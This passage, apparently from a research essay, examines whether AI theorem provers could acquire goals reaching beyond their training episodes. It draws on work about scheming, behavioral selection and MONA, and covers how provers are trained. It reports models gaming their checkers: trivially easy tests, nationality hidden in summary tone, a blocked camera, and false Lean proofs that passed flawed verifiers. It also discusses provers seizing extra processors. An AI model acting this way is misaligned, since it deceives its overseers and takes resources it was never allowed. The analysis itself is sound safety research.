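If the last attempt left none, the update is again −0.009, because the 0.5 that the prover inherits raises both terms equally and cancels out. Training therefore makes writing rarer, and the average reward falls from 0.66 towards 0.3. If the algorithm instead credited each choice with the reward from its own episode and the next, writing would gain 0.4 overall, the update would be 0.09 × 0.4 = +0.036, and writing would become more common.

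An algorithm for raising reward can lower it like this because the formula treats x, and everything else the prover starts with, as unaffected by the prover's outputs. When outputs do change what later episodes start with, the formula leaves out that effect. The lease on tomorrow's processors and failing on purpose to get easier statements later are similar cases. Both reduce reward in the current episode, so per-episode credit discourages them.

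### What costs nothing

If the prover sometimes finishes early and writes its notes in the time left over, writing them doesn't lower its reward. The average update is therefore zero, and training neither strengthens nor weakens the habit. The same is true of a preference about what happens after the episode, as long as it doesn't change the prover's outputs during the episode. Per-episode credit penalizes looking ahead only when doing so lowers the reward for that episode.

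Joe Carlsmith examined goals of this kind in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems would fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. He imagines training a system to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn the goal "maximize gold coins over all time", and this might score just as well. A prover could similarly learn the goal of getting as many proofs accepted as possible over all time. If its attempts really are isolated, its best output in each one is the same as if its goal were only to get the present proof accepted.

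Such a goal might arise in several ways without any reward for its later effects. It may be simpler, since it doesn't have to specify when to stop. Carlsmith notes that a simpler goal might also free some capacity for the task, and so earn more reward than one limited to the episode. A goal that loses a little reward may also survive, because training doesn't remove every imperfection. Humans are something like a precedent, since some people care about effects a trillion years away, even though evolution has been running for only a few billion years and can't have selected anyone for such effects.

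The human precedent seems weaker for provers. A person who plans for next winter has more surviving children, so evolution rewarded planning over decades before anyone extended it to trillions of years. A prover that is reset after each one-hour attempt gets practice in planning only an hour ahead. Thinking about later attempts also takes up working space, as in the argument about extra modelling. And a prover that acts on a longer-term goal loses reward whenever that goal conflicts with success on the current attempt, unless it carefully hides the goal during training.

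Developers can also deliberately train a system to have long-term goals while giving reward early. In one of Carlsmith's examples, they want a system to maximise a company's long-term profit, so they reward actions that look likely to do so. If they judge those actions well enough, aiming at long-term profit may be the system's best way to earn the reward. A laboratory that rewarded a prover for lemmas according to their likely value to future mathematics would do much the same.

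### The episode that training enforces

All this assumes that we know where an episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The first is a natural-looking unit, such as one chess game or one conversation. The second is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a system for not optimising. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode is at most six months, because later events can't affect any update. It may be much shorter, but developers can't shorten it just by calling a shorter unit an episode.

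Training can reward effects beyond a single episode. Language models are a simple example, if the prediction of each token, or fragment of text, counts as an episode. The computation behind one prediction is also available for later ones, so training rewards computation that helps only with later predictions.

Selection between systems can have the same effect. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers train 1,000 agents on a video game for 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that gave up reward in early games to do better in the last would have an advantage, even if each agent's training algorithm assigned credit one game at a time. He thinks this kind of selection may exert much weaker pressure than the training updates. For a prover, one would therefore want to know how the laboratory chooses between finished versions, whether later attempts can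 use a library of earlier proofs, and whether anyone changes old rewards later.

### What survives selection

More recent work treats training as selecting motives through the behaviour they produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three kinds of motive that could all do as well as possible under a simple model of reinforcement learning. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to its motives keeping their influence. A schemer has a more distant goal and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives that together earn full reward.

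The three candidates earn equal reward, so other considerations have to decide between them. Nearly all of the many possible long-term goals would give a system a reason to scheme, which favours scheming if training picks more or less at random. Speed counts against scheming, because a schemer has to work out why behaving well serves its goal, and a bundle of habits can skip this step. Unused parts of a system may also disappear, so a schemer that only pursues reward in training may end up simply wanting reward.

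The main objection to kludges is that they do badly in new situations, where no existing habit fits but a system that wanted reward could work out what to do. This objection is strong for a general assistant with hundreds of kinds of task, but much weaker for a prover, because training rewards only the kernel's verdict, and trying to close the open subgoals is useful for every new statement. A handful of motives may also be enough when developers use only a few kinds of reward function, according to the same analysis. So a prover trained only on Lean files seems less likely than many other systems to develop a long-term goal. This is less reassuring if its developers also train it to write software, run experiments and manage machines.

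These arguments are about plausibility, and nobody has measured how strong the pressures are relative to each other. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out the effects of a system reflecting on its own motives. This matters here because a prover that reflects might come to see the boundary between its episodes as arbitrary.

### Short-sighted learners that cooperated

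*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an experiment with the same structure as the case of the notes on the disk. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learner changes the data it will later receive. In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma played against its own previous choice, which it can't see. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 points per step and always defecting averages −1/2, but defecting scores higher on any single step.

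The experimenters set the learning algorithm to count only the present step's reward, so a properly myopic learner should defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, almost never learned to cooperate.

That changed when the experimenters added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward and the inner algorithm stayed the same, but with large populations and frequent copying the agents often learned to cooperate. Part of the reason is that the copying can be based on learners' performance over more than one step. But cooperation appeared even when copying took place after every step, so there must be another reason too. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copying also favored cooperators because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating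 a moment ago, and so tends to be collecting the benefit.

An experiment tested this with Q-learning, a method that estimates how good each action is from the rewards that have followed it. A prover that learned about note-writing in this way, without recording whether there were already notes on the disk, would receive rewards of about 0.7 during a long run of writing and about 0.3 during a long run of not writing. It might therefore learn to estimate that writing brings a higher immediate reward. In the experiment, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents came to cooperate most of the time, but only when they started with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and a first step set up as if they had just cooperated. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. The result shows that this kind of failure is possible, but gives little idea of how common it would be.

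The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. With provers, each one's notes would help a rival. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the plain algorithm, though with ten learners and copying after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

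Swapping did worse in a simulated news recommender, where the choice of articles could change readers' interests and drive some of them away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the readership more, and swapping didn't noticeably reduce that change. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is poorly suited to cases where the copies become different from one another, because the best behaviour then differs between them.

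These were tiny systems, and the agent in the dilemma had a single parameter. They are still good evidence that limiting the reward to one step or one episode doesn't guarantee that the resulting behaviour will be optimised only for that step or episode. If a laboratory trained twenty provers without wiping their disks between episodes and kept copying the best, it would be selecting for provers that leave useful notes for later episodes, however it assigned credit.

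### Foresight from an overseer

If developers want a system to plan but don't want it to find plans of its own that nobody understands, they could reward single steps and let a person supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

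r(s, a) + the reward it can expect later.

MONA replaces this with

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simple causal diagram of the two methods, that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not its later ones. It still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

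They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps succeed only in combination. They compared the methods in three settings, giving both the same feedback:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.
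- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the basis of the summary. The experimenters had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
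- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. With MONA it pushed in one.

Hacking returned in the loan task when approval depended on results. The experimenters replaced the judgement of the summary with the score that a frozen copy of the model got when it read the summary and made the decision. The system being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries. An overseer who waits for results before giving approval in effect lengthens the episode.

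MONA doesn't stop a hack that takes only one step, such as code that just lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues say it would also make some good moves difficult or impossible to learn, such as the one that experts at first took for a blunder but that helped DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They don't recommend the method for present systems, because developers can still usually notice and patch reward hacking in them.

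MONA seems a poor tradeoff for a prover that only writes Lean files. An overseer would mark down some lemmas because they seem pointless until the last line of the proof, although the kernel can judge the finished proof almost perfectly. The tradeoff is better if the system also rents processors. Nobody can check the consequences of a month of spending the way a kernel checks a proof, and under MONA a rental would earn reward only if the overseer could see the point of it at the time.

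The only 2026 follow-up found is a small study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which uses the grid world. In the data that the DeepMind team had released for a neural-network version, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA, it did the former in no cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best run again showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

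That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer, but it suggests that building an overseer good enough to teach the task is a large part of the work.

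### Short in time, unlimited in space

A prover that cares only about the next hour can still have reason to acquire many processors for that hour. If taking 290 more would raise its chance of success from about 10% to 95%, myopia gives it no reason to refrain. This is why the boxed myopic agent described earlier needed a sealed room as well as a short episode.

Indifference to the future also removes some deterrents. A prover that cared about later episodes might leave a hospital's computers alone because its developers would otherwise find out and retrain it. The prospect of retraining would not deter a myopic prover if its developers could find out only after the hour was up.

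The same recklessness makes such a system easier to catch. Developers can offer a system high reward for doing something they would disapprove of, and see whether it accepts. Carlsmith argues that a system which wants only reward in the episode will accept, while one with longer plans may refuse to protect those plans. He also points out that if no takeover could succeed within six months, a system whose episodes are shorter than that has no reason to help with one. It might report another AI's plot if doing so earned it reward.

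Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that a wish for reward may be easy to satisfy, since a grader can simply assign a high score. A prover that wanted only acceptance in this episode would have no reason to take 290 more processors if its developers offered to record a success. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly expects fitness-seekers to have preferences that are "more materially and temporally bounded" than those of schemers. This is plausible for systems that are content with a score, but the developers wanted a proof and can't keep giving out scores without one. If the prover instead wants this theorem settled within the hour, a recorded success won't satisfy it without a proof.

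### Longer episodes, copies and memory

Limiting a prover's concern to the current episode is a weaker safeguard when episodes are longer. Suppose a prover could spend 30 days arranging access to ten times as many processors. The plan would be useless in a one-hour attempt. In a 180-day project, it would leave 150 days at ten times the speed. Even if the prover did no mathematics in the first 30 days, it would have more than eight times as much computing for the proof as if it had started immediately with the original processors.

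An episode can also become longer than anyone intended. Carlsmith imagines a system that cares about a reward stored in a database and wants nobody ever to edit the entry. That goal doesn't end with the task, so the system would have a reason to guard the database indefinitely. He warns developers to be careful about changing old rewards, since this could teach a system to care about whether its rewards are later changed. A laboratory training a prover would be tempted to make such changes if it discovered a bug in its checker, because it would have good reason to withdraw rewards for false proofs.

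Copies of the prover could give it a reason to write notes even if it cares only about its reward in the current episode. In the disk example, if the prover can't see whether the disk holds notes but knows that a copy of itself made the last attempt and faced the same choice, it might reason that its predecessor probably chose as it does. It would then expect a reward of 0.7 if it writes notes and 0.3 if it doesn't, so it would write them. This reasoning is controversial because nothing the prover does now can put notes on the disk an hour ago. Per-episode credit would push against it, as the calculation above showed, but a capable system might still reason this way in situations that training never covered. Showing the prover the disk before it chooses removes this reason for writing, because it can then see that not writing gives the higher reward, 0.8 rather than 0.7 if the disk holds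 notes and 0.3 rather than 0.2 if it doesn't.

A copy of a system may also care about the reward other copies receive, even if its developers don't intend it to. According to a forum discussion of systems that seek reward, the text they learn from usually refers to an AI by the name of the model, as though all its copies were one individual. A system might therefore start out wanting reward for every copy. Training would discourage this if copies' episodes interacted, for example if one copy could give up some of its own reward to cover for another. If episodes are isolated, wanting reward for every copy doesn't reduce the reward any copy earns, so the desire may survive. For near-future systems that seek reward, one person's tentative estimate in the discussion was 55% for wanting it only in the present episode and 45% for wanting it more widely. On that estimate, developers can't safely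 assume that such a system cares only about the present episode.

Lasting memory combines these problems. The disk in the example was a mistake, but a laboratory working on a conjecture for six months would want its prover to keep notes between attempts. If each attempt were rewarded only for its own result, the prover would learn to neglect the notes whenever they took time from the current attempt. The obvious fix is to reward notes for how much they help later, but that starts training the prover to act for results beyond the episode.

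## How provers are trained in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the systems that proved the most theorems were general-purpose language models, which also write software and answer questions about history. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Lean, and it solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a competition for North American undergraduates. The case that a prover cares about nothing beyond its proof is strongest for a program that has only written Lean, so it matters how far real systems have moved away from doing only that. Their training also shows how a prover can learn to use more or less computing power without wanting computing power.

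### AlphaProof and search by single steps

AlphaProof became well known in 2024, when it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model combined with AlphaZero, the algorithm that earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

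AlphaProof treats proof states like chess positions and tactics like moves. A proof state lists the available hypotheses and the goals that remain open, and a tactic is a Lean command, such as `constructor`, that turns one proof state into another. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the network's training on proofs began with human proofs from libraries such as Mathlib, where it learned to predict the tactic a person had used in each proof state.

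There are too few human proofs in Lean to provide much training, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports a total of 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per original problem if both counts describe the same pool. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements, and each verified result reinforced the network. A mistranslated problem may well be false, but it is still useful practice because disproofs also reinforce the network. In the terms of the Riemann scenario, AlphaProof practised settling statements as well as proving them.

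It also loses points for every step it takes. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) uses the same rule for a program that analyses security protocols, and deducts one point per step, so a five-step proof scores −5. The network learns to estimate this score from a proof state, which amounts to estimating how many steps remain. When a tactic splits a goal into two subgoals, both must be proved, and the search works first on the one with the worse estimate.

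Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built a small open prover on the same plan, which makes the details easier to see. Their Reaper-1 began as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general language model with 1.7 billion parameters. At an ordinary proof state, its search follows the tactic with the highest value of

γ^(n−1) + c × P × √N / (1 + Nₐ).

Here n is the estimated number of steps to the end of the proof, including this one, and γ is 0.99. P is the probability that the policy assigns to the tactic, N is the number of times the search has visited the proof state, Nₐ is the number of times it has followed this tactic, and c is a slowly growing weight. The first part slightly favours shorter routes, since it is 0.96 for five steps and 0.83 for twenty. The second part favours tactics that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried.

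Fixed code also sets how much effort each proof state gets. With Reaper-1's settings, a state that the search visits 8,192 times, the limit the developers chose for the whole search, receives about a dozen rounds of six new tactic suggestions. The trained network proposes tactics and estimates distances, but it does not control whether the search continues.

During the Olympiad, DeepMind also continued AlphaProof's training on variations of the contest problems that the system itself generated, reinforcing each success until the system found a full solution. Some problems took up to three days. The whole loop serves to prove one theorem, but DeepMind describes reinforcing a tactic only for its part in a proof of some variation, not for helping with the real problem a day later. If developers also rewarded the system for generating variations that proved useful later, they would be giving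 credit across episodes.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover and proofs written with Lean's help

Other provers write long stretches of proof at once and use Lean much as a programmer uses a compiler. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan, describes one with 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active at a time.

Meituan started from an early version of its general-purpose model. Older Meituan models translated problems into Lean and wrote proof attempts, and the company trained the new model on the attempts that passed its checks. It also included material on conversation, programming, tool use, general knowledge and safety so that the prover would keep its other abilities.

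The next stage is expert iteration, in which the model attempts a large set of statements, checking tools discard the failures, and the model trains on the successful attempts before trying the statements again. It practises three skills: translating problems into Lean, writing complete proofs, and sketching, which means proving the main theorem from lemmas it has not yet proved. Meituan includes only one successful attempt per problem in each training set, favouring attempts that are shorter or call Lean less often.

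The last stage of each round is reinforcement learning with a variant of a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same statement. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. This score replaces the raw reward in the update described earlier. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing because the attempts don't differ, so Meituan keeps only statements that the model proves some of the time. The reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof and whether the proof leaves the original statement intact, a check that Meituan had to strengthen after the model learned to get around it.

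With 32 attempts per problem, the same trained prover solved 4.9% of PutnamBench when it wrote proofs without help, 10.4% when it could call Lean, and 28.9% when it could also divide the problem up by sketching a proof. Adding a search over lemmas and allowing 118 attempts raised this to 41.5%.

Selecting statements by past results links one episode to later ones, a possibility the earlier discussion treated as hypothetical. Meituan stops using a statement to generate training examples once the model has proved it on every try for two rounds in a row. A prover that deliberately failed an easy statement once every two rounds could keep it in use. But credit limited to one episode would discourage this.

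ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 was also trained to use tools. It solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) puts its score on PutnamBench at nearly 88%, but Meituan points out that nobody outside ByteDance knows the search budget behind that figure. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad and later proved open problems posed by Paul Erdős. But in *LeanMarathon* (2026), Aristotle failed to formalise either of two research papers after tens of hours, while a different arrangement of agents formalised all seven target theorems.

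Training can also reward individual steps of a proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean to score each tactic. In a failed proof, every tactic before the first error gets one score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it gets another. This training raised an existing 7-billion-parameter prover from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, but didn't improve its results on harder undergraduate material. In most settings the method beat training on whole-proof verdicts alone. Like MONA, it scores single steps, but Lean checks only whether a step is valid, while an overseer can also consider whether it will be useful. In a failed proof, a pointless rewrite before the first error therefore gets the same score as the key idea.

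### General models that work for days

Moalla and colleagues built a simple loop in which a general model edits a Lean file and gets back error messages and a list of open goals after each edit. The model can also search Mathlib and test proof fragments. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the result against the original statement. If the proof fails, a language model summarizes what has been proved, what went wrong and which lemmas were useful, and the first model starts again from the current file. This continues until a proof passes or the cost reaches a cap.

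One successful attempt went through 1,123 such summaries, and the longest ran for 95 active hours. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the loop settled eight of 236 statements that a public collection listed as open. Some of this persistence comes from the loop, which restarts the model after each failure and whose summaries discourage it from giving up. A model that had only learned to work well for an hour could therefore appear to have pursued a theorem for four days.

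Training on proofs alone no longer gives a clear advantage. In Meituan's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved only 1.2% of PutnamBench in 32 attempts, and Meituan concluded that skill at formal proof doesn't readily come from general reasoning. Months later, in Moalla and colleagues' loop, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 642 of the 672 problems for about $6 a problem. The loop also gave the model Lean's error messages, which probably explains much of the gap. An inexpensive general model in the same loop solved 43 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, compared with 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean.

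Other groups give such models more freedom. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests agents on conjectures about integer sequences. Each agent has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the agent's remaining time and tokens. It can work for up to 72 hours and spend up to $50 or $200 per conjecture, depending on the problem set. The same paper describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, revise proof sketches from a shared pool and can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, a specialised prover. Gemini decides when to use AlphaProof, although a person sets up the whole system.

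Far less is public about how companies trained the models behind OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), Google's AI co-mathematician (May 2026), and Aletheia, the Gemini-based agent that, as *LeanMarathon* recounts, solved the main case of a 1980 problem of Erdős and Ronald Graham on its own. As far as is publicly known, neither company has described the reward functions, the length of the training episodes, or any penalty for using computation, or said whether the models trained on research projects lasting days. Moalla and colleagues even had to infer which model powers one of DeepMind's proving agents, because DeepMind had not named it.

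| | AlphaProof | LongCat-Flash-Prover | General models in long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read before proof training | Text for a language model, then human proofs in Lean | A general model's training text, including code | General text and code; details undisclosed |
| Available actions | One Lean tactic at a time | Statements, sketches and proofs in Lean; calls to checking tools | Edits to Lean files and library searches; in some set-ups, a command line |
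| Length of an episode | One search for a proof or disproof | One attempt, with several calls to Lean | Undisclosed in training; up to 95 active hours in use |
| What earns reward | A verified result, less a charge per step | An accepted proof of the unaltered statement | Undisclosed |
| Who sets the compute budget | Developers | Developers | Experimenters or customers, usually through a cost cap |

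The 95 hours in the table are the length of one attempt by a model that had already been trained. Moalla and colleagues didn't change the model's parameters, so nothing it did in that time was rewarded. The working file and the summaries serve the same purpose as the notes on the disk in the earlier example. They are useful, but the attempt didn't train the model to write them at the expense of its current work. A developer who trained a model on runs like these, and rewarded each round for the eventual proof, would be rewarding plans that last several days.

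### Learning how much to compute

Rewarding a prover only for accepted proofs does not penalize long reasoning. If longer reasoning finds more proofs, it appears in more of the successful attempts, so training reinforces it. Kim and Yun note that reinforcement learning for reasoning encourages long chains of thought, citing DeepSeek-R1 among others. DeepSeek rewarded that family of models mainly for correct answers, and their reasoning grew much longer during training.

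Some lengthening can also come from how the training method calculates updates, rather than from any judgement that more thinking would help. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's update by its length. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly as a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens, so training reduces long failures less than short ones. Meituan divides by a constant instead to remove this bias.

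A penalty per step pushes the other way, and in Reaper-1 training reduced the number of steps without reliably reducing computing time. On 151 problems that three successive versions all solved, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps after the imitation stage to 11.2 after four rounds of reinforcement learning and 5.2 after the fifth. Meanwhile, the typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean's typical time to run one rose from 12 milliseconds to 43. Multiplying average steps by typical time gives a very rough estimate of 260 milliseconds per proof after the imitation stage, 170 after the fourth round and 225 after the fifth. By this estimate, computing time rose in the last round even though the number of steps fell by more than half.

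Wang and colleagues see some progress in this, since the later proofs rely more on useful intermediate results. They also list a limitation, which is that the model packs several operations into one action and so lowers the apparent effort without doing less work. A model penalized for each action can learn to do this without having any view about how much computing hardware its developer owns.

The penalty misses other computation too. For a proof with branches, Reaper-1 counts only the steps in the longest branch. If every tactic but the last in each branch split its goal in two, a proof ten steps deep would contain 1,023 tactics but incur a penalty of only ten points. The penalty also ignores the search, so a five-step proof loses five points whether the search found it on the tenth simulation or the eight-thousandth. Such a prover learns to prefer short proofs, which is different from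 learning to save processor time.

Developers can charge for time directly. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* uses the reward

R = −(1 + βb + αt + τh),

where b penalises steps that open up too many options, t grows with the seconds that the step takes, h penalises steps that run out of time, and the Greek letters are weights. This catches the overstuffed parcel. It also has a side effect, because a step takes longer on a busy machine, and the reward then depends slightly on the state of the hardware. Like the busy checker described earlier, this would reward a capable enough prover for predicting the machine's load. Lean can measure work in heartbeats, which count memory allocations instead of seconds. A charge per heartbeat would encourage thrift without teaching the prover much about the machine.

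Working for a long time and writing short proofs are both ways of using allotted compute, and neither involves a preference about how much is allotted or how many processors exist. The tool in *OEIS Open* comes nearer to such a preference, because it lets an agent read its remaining budget and plan accordingly, perhaps by abandoning an approach that would use too much of what is left. But an agent can plan this way without wanting a larger budget.

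More compute produces more proofs, but often only a few more. Reaper-1 solved 188 of 244 miniF2F problems with 512 simulations per search and 195 with 8,192, sixteen times as many. In Moalla and colleagues' loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 of 100 formalised research problems with a cap of $25 per problem, and 73 with a cap of $150. GPT-5.6 Sol needed less than $9 to reach 66. A system that wanted more theorems proved would often do better with a stronger model than with more compute for its current one. The exceptions are likely to be very hard problems, where long attempts have sometimes succeeded after many failures.

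### What the training favours

Every reward that the developers of these specialised provers describe scores text, sometimes with a penalty for steps or time. Such a reward can't distinguish a prover that wants a theorem settled from one that only produces proofs if both write the same Lean.

Most current provers lack a former extra safeguard, ignorance of the world. Even the small Reaper-1 began as a general language model, so it probably knows roughly what a computer is. Drexler expected training for one task to remove whatever that task doesn't need. Meituan's results give this slight support, since its prover scored slightly below the related general-purpose model on six of eight tests of broader ability. But the losses were small. On a set of hard science questions, the prover scored 79.2% and the general-purpose model 80.5%. Meituan had deliberately included general material in training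 to keep those abilities, which is a sensible commercial choice but the opposite of the STEM-only training that Hubinger described.

Habit explains much of what a search-based prover does. Reaper-1's policy learns to imitate tactics from its own successful proofs, so it becomes more likely to use similar tactics in similar proof states. Its estimate of the remaining steps is closer to a goal, because the search uses it to choose the tactic that seems likely to finish the current proof soonest. But when Wang and colleagues switched the estimate off, the prover solved 193 problems instead of 195, and its proofs were about 6% longer. The goal-like part of the system therefore contributed little at that budget. The estimate is also part of a formula that anyone can read and that compares only Lean tactics.

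It is harder to tell whether Meituan's prover has a goal, because a single network decides when to call Lean, when to sketch and when to change course. A goal of getting the current proof accepted in the current episode would fit its reward very well, but so would a large collection of good habits. Finer rewards like Kim and Yun's probably make habits a little more likely, since they reinforce a valid tactic immediately, even when the whole proof fails.

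The usual updates give a prover no credit for reward in later episodes, but the way Meituan chooses statements and AlphaProof's contest training both link one round to the next. If a laboratory also kept whichever version progressed fastest over several rounds, it would add the kind of selection that led the short-sighted learners studied by Krueger and colleagues to cooperate.

A goal about the theorem itself seems most plausible in the general models. They were trained on text about mathematicians and data centres, some of them can run commands, and their work may involve deciding which approach should get more machine time. OpenAI and Google have not disclosed whether training rewarded such decisions. If a company trained its model on short problems and relied on a loop like the one in *h1* for persistence, the arguments for task-bounded dispositions apply fairly well. If it rewarded the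 model for finishing week-long projects in which getting more processors helped, the reward would also have strengthened planning about processors.

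## What provers do when the checker can be fooled

A flaw in the checker can help show whether a prover aims to settle theorems or only to get its files accepted, because a false proof achieves only the second. Developers never set out to run this test, but at least two provers have learned to get false proofs past a flawed checker, and their behavior is some evidence about what their training produced.

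### Theorems that Lean never checked

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025, in 671-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, and the small one solved 13 that the large one had missed. The small model often did so with an unusual family of lemmas about the sizes of sets, which never appeared in the large model's proofs. The paper presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs.

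Neither proof was valid. On 1 May, a user who had tried the small model wrote in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), on the Lean community's chat server, that the printed proofs seemed to establish nothing of substance. Other users tested the proofs and found the cause the same day.

Lean lets people leave a placeholder in an unfinished proof, and normally warns them that the theorem depends on it. One of Lean's search commands inserts this placeholder automatically when it can't finish a step. If the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped before issuing the warning or passing the theorem to the kernel. It reported no error, and DeepSeek's software counted the proof as a success. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, stresses that the fault was in Lean's front end, not its kernel.

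Rute counts at least three affected solutions, two in PutnamBench and one in miniF2F. Users in the thread place the miniF2F solution in the validation set, which DeepSeek also used in training, so that solution may not have affected the published score on the test set.

DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which was about ten months old at the time. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) says that the bug affected versions before 4.20.0. Rute wrote on 5 May 2025 that newer versions had already fixed it, but he didn't say which ones. He may have meant the missing warning, since a user who pasted the miniF2F proof into Lean's online editor on 1 May saw a warning.

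The small model's false proofs also passed a different check on a later version of Lean. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the model on PutnamBench with Lean 4.15.0. Their ordinary check accepted a proof if it compiled and a scan did not find the placeholder. They then had Lean list the axioms each accepted theorem depended on, and removed any theorem that relied on the placeholder.

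| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

This failure differed slightly from the one in 2025. In Lean 4.9.0 the theorem was missing, so a request for its axioms returned an error that it didn't exist. In 4.15.0 the theorem was there, with the placeholder among its axioms, but the ordinary check missed the placeholder because it looked in the wrong place.

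The model's parameters stayed the same, so the extra false proofs came only from trying more often or searching harder. Going from 32 to 128 independent attempts added one real proof and four false ones. The tree search, which returns to branches whose attempts compile, added nine real proofs and eight false ones. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to the search, and each result comes from a single run. But any search that counts every accepted proof as a success will favour a false proof if the model can write one.

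Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to go too far in predicting that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Vamshi and Yang applied the same audit to two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a small version of Kimina-Prover, and found no such proofs on any of four benchmarks. Training can strengthen a trick only if the prover happens to produce it and the checker accepts it. Kimina's developers have their own checking server, which marked one of DeepSeek's printed proofs as incomplete, so Kimina-Prover may never have been rewarded for this trick.

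### Cheating that spread in twenty steps

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes a sudden surge in the share of accepted attempts around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, as cheating spread. The checking software, which came from existing open-source tools, required a file to compile and its target theorem to match the original. It let the prover edit everything around the theorem, including imports and helper definitions. Long proofs need helper lemmas, but this freedom also let the prover change what the file as a whole established while leaving the theorem's wording intact.

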